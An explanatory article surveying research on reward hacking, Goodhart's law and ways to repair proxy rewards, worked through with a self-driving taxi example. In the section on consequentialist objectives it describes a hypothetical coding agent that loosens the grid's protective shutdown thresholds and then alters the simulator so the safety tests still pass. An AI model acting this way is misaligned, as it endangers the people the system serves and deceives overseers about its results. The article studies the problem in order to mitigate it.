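In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the fact that designers choose a proxy with some ordinary behaviour in mind. They represent this behaviour with a base policy, such as a model of how people drive. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys because the two are correlated when people drive normally.

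Their definition of reward hacking has two parts. The proxy must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and optimising the proxy must lead to a lower true return than the base policy's. The definition therefore excludes proxies without this correlation and agents that improve on the base policy by less than their designer hoped.

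It also leads to a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. Let P be a new policy's gain in average proxy reward and T its gain in average true reward. Then

T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's. It is the average of (r − 1)² over the base policy's visits, where r is the new policy's frequency for each combination of state and action divided by the base policy's.

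The bound follows from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Part of the gain P may come from the remainder, which adds nothing to the true reward, but χ² limits the size of that part.

For example, suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The same proxy gain is therefore better evidence of a true gain when behaviour has changed less.

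If the new policy does something that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. This happens at the roundabout if the base policy never goes round twice. The bound also requires r, a correlation between numerical rewards at single steps, and the engineer can't calculate r from an expert's ranking of whole drives.

### When to stop training

The rise and fall of the true reward has a geometric explanation. A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the expected return under that reward increases as the point moves in that direction. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy's direction increases the return under both.

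Only some combinations of frequencies are possible, so the point eventually reaches a boundary and has to turn. The proxy can then keep rising along the boundary while the true reward falls.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use this picture to decide when to stop optimising the proxy. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the engineer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, he can continue training as long as each step would increase the reward under every reward function within that angle. If θ is 30 degrees, he can continue while the policy moves in a direction within 60 degrees of the proxy's.

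The rule protects against the worst case, so it can stop too soon. At the stopping point, going further would lower one possible true reward but raise most of the others. The rule also needs a believable value for θ. A perfect coefficient on 12 drives doesn't provide one, because drives the expert never saw may separate the two directions widely.

### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for a fixed proxy. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them.

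Behaving at random is usually harmless in this setting. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies on the floor. A highly capable robot optimising an arbitrary reward function could do much more damage. The researchers call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two cases.

Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's wishes that a safe proxy must contain:

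bits ≥ D/p.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome. If V is the safety threshold and q is roughly the value of optimising an unrelated reward function, then

D = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)).

With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits. A complete ranking of 12 drives contains at most log₂(12!), or about 29 bits. The engineer's formula also includes what he already knew about driving, but that knowledge would have to supply nearly all of the 2.3 million bits.

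One of the theorem's strong assumptions is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one crash is bad reveals nothing about the next crash. A second version lets groups of similar outcomes share a value, and the requirement remains large if the agent can rarely reach any particular group. But the groups must still be independent, and real preferences probably have much more structure. The researchers leave a fuller treatment to future work.

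The theorem is therefore weak evidence about a taxi controller that can only steer, accelerate and brake, but more relevant to agents with a wide range of actions. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and optimises a proxy based on the number of outages and the results of simulated safety tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass.

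They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even if the designer can supply very little information, optimising some proxy by some limited amount beats random behaviour. The proof assumes that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite, and that policies which look equally good in advance can differ in practice. It shows that a suitable amount of optimisation exists, but not how to find it.

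### Ranking the new behaviour

The obvious response to the roundabout is to show the examiner the trained car's drive and ask her to add it to her ranking of 12. Because the list is already sorted, this takes at most four comparisons. She puts the new drive last. The reward function now reverses 12 of the 78 pairs, so its coefficient falls to (66 − 12)/78, or 0.69.

Another candidate reward function rewards each checkpoint only once. It gives the circling car 1 point, less than the 4.5 it gives the worst ordinary drive, so this candidate scores 1 on the longer ranking. The engineer can switch to it and train again. Nearly all the extra effort goes into the new training run, and the examiner has very little more to do.

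The next agent might drive through red lights, since neither the reward function nor the 13 drives cover them. Each round exposes only the faults that the latest agent exploits. Marklund and colleagues similarly argue that a designer can usually fix a failure after seeing it, but there may be too many possible failures to list in advance. The remedy also fails if no candidate reward function handles the new case correctly, and the engineer then has to write one.

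The result can depend on what the examiner compares the new behaviour with. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show this with a small grid where a robot has to water tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for visiting a sprinkler, which makes the tomatoes look watered when they are not. One method they tested used preferences that compared the current agent's runs only with each other. All the runs headed for the sprinkler, and the better ones watered a few more tomatoes on the way. The method therefore raised the rewards along that path, and the robot never explored the rest of the grid. Comparing the agent's runs with those of a different policy avoided this problem.

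In the taxi example, the examiner should therefore rank the new drives alongside the old ones, because ranking a dozen drives that all circle the roundabout would reveal very little.

### Staying near known behaviour

The engineer can also discourage the agent from leaving familiar behaviour. Instead of the proxy return alone, he maximises

proxy return − β × (distance from the base policy),

where a larger β keeps the agent closer. Developers of language models commonly do this with a penalty on changes in the probabilities of the model's actions.

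Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the penalty should compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, rather than just their action probabilities. A slight change in steering at every moment barely alters those probabilities, but it can take a car off the road. They tested both approaches on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and a language model. Penalising differences in visits gave better true performance in every environment. The penalty on actions was hard to tune in some of them, because no setting both prevented hacking and allowed much improvement. Tuning would be harder still for an engineer without access to the true reward.

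The drawback is that an agent kept close to a mediocre policy remains mediocre. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this remedy with weaker base policies, some of which imitated only a handful of demonstrations. Correcting the proxy worked better than the penalty, even though in most of the tasks they chose the penalty's best form and strength by looking at the true reward, an advantage no practitioner would have.

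Staying close therefore suits a firm whose taxis already drive well and need small improvements. Stopping training early involves a similar trade-off, since it gives up some improvement that further training might bring.

### Checking with a separate measure

In the best-of-100 example, the engineer could detect the inflated score with a second measure whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. The winner would average 3.5 on the first measure, which he used to select it, and 1.8 on the second, which gives an unbiased estimate of its true value.

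He could instead use both measures to select. Their average has a smaller error, so the winner's true value would rise from about 1.8 to about 2.0. But he would have no unused measure left to check the winner.

New recordings provide an easy check on the coefficient. Suppose all 100 candidates have a coefficient of 0.5 over the full range of drives, but their scores on any 12 drives vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the errors were independent, the candidate with the highest score on the first 12 drives would score about 0.88 on those and about 0.5 on the next 12. The inflation would probably be smaller in practice, because all the candidates are scored on the same drives and so share some of the error.

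To detect the roundabout problem, the engineer has to measure the trained agent's own behaviour, for example by counting the trips that reach their destination, because fresh recordings of ordinary driving won't reveal it. The measure must also cover something that the reward function misses, as the separate formula did for the robot that pressed too hard while scratching a patient. If he keeps retraining until this second measure looks good, he is selecting on it too, and it gradually stops being an independent check.

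### Repairing a proxy with preferences

A handwritten reward function may be right about most behaviour and badly wrong about a few steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose keeping the function and learning a correction to it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), also needs a reference policy, such as an existing controller. Each round has four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward function.
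2. Record a number of runs by this agent and the same number by the reference policy.
3. Collect a preference for every pair made up of one run from each.
4. Fit a neural network that adds a correction to the original reward at each step.

Many corrections would satisfy the same preferences. If people prefer an ordinary drive to circling the roundabout, the program could raise the reward for ordinary driving or lower the reward for extra laps. PBRR favours lowering it. The program minimises

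preference loss + λ₁A + λ₂B,

where the preference loss is the standard cross-entropy. A is the average squared correction to both runs in pairs that the original proxy ordered correctly. B is the average squared correction to the preferred run in pairs that it ordered wrongly. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the number of correctly ordered pairs grows, so the program can still make other changes later.

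On the tomato grid, the reference policy watered only three tomatoes, but people would still prefer its runs to those of a robot that stayed at the sprinkler. With the standard loss alone, the program raised the rewards along the reference policy's path, and the new agent copied that path instead of looking for the other tomatoes. Adding the extra terms A and B made the program mainly lower the reward for the sprinkler.

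The method uses a lot of preferences:

| Task | Runs from each policy | Preferences per round | Preferences after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | 19 | 361 | 722 |
| Traffic | 19 | 361 | 722 |
| Insulin | 39 | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Pandemic | 79 | 6,241 | 12,482 |

The researchers generated all the labels from the true reward, with occasional errors that were more common in close comparisons. A person who spent ten seconds on each pair would need about 35 hours for two rounds of the pandemic task. Ranking that task's 158 runs would take at most 1,009 comparisons per round if the person's preferences were transitive. Each round also requires training a new agent.

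After two rounds, PBRR had a clearly higher true return than every comparison method on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, traffic, it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. By the end of the experiments, it had matched or beaten every comparison method on all four tasks and outperformed the reference policy on each. These results are averages over only three random seeds.

PBRR was also steadier on every task except insulin. The method that learned from scratch sometimes got worse as it received more preferences. After 1,800 preferences on the tomato grid, it had learned to reward the robot for being on any square with a tomato. The robot stayed on one such square and left the other tomatoes dry.

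A good reference policy helps less than one might expect. Results were largely unchanged when the researchers replaced it with an untrained policy that acted more or less at random. The reference policy only has to behave in ways that differ usefully from the agent's behaviour. A taxi firm could generate random drives in a simulator, but not on the road.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that PBRR eventually produces a policy at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes unlimited data, error-free preferences based on regret, recordings that cover everything the two policies might do, and training that finds the best policy for the repaired reward. The experiments met none of these conditions fully, and they used preferences based on total reward because regret was too hard to compute.

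The method is also not guaranteed to find the best policy. Suppose there are four routes and the proxy ranks them A, B, C, D, from best to worst. The reference policy takes C, which is actually better than A, so one comparison is enough to lower A's reward, and the agent switches to B. If B is the best route, the repair has succeeded after a single preference. But if D is the best and B is only better than C, the next comparison confirms that B beats C, and nothing prompts the program to try D. The paper describes a version with extra exploration to handle such cases, but the experiments didn't use it.

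When the researchers trained new agents on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated on the insulin task. They advise training the final agent for the same number of steps as the agents used in the repair, because longer training can produce behaviour that none of the comparisons covered.
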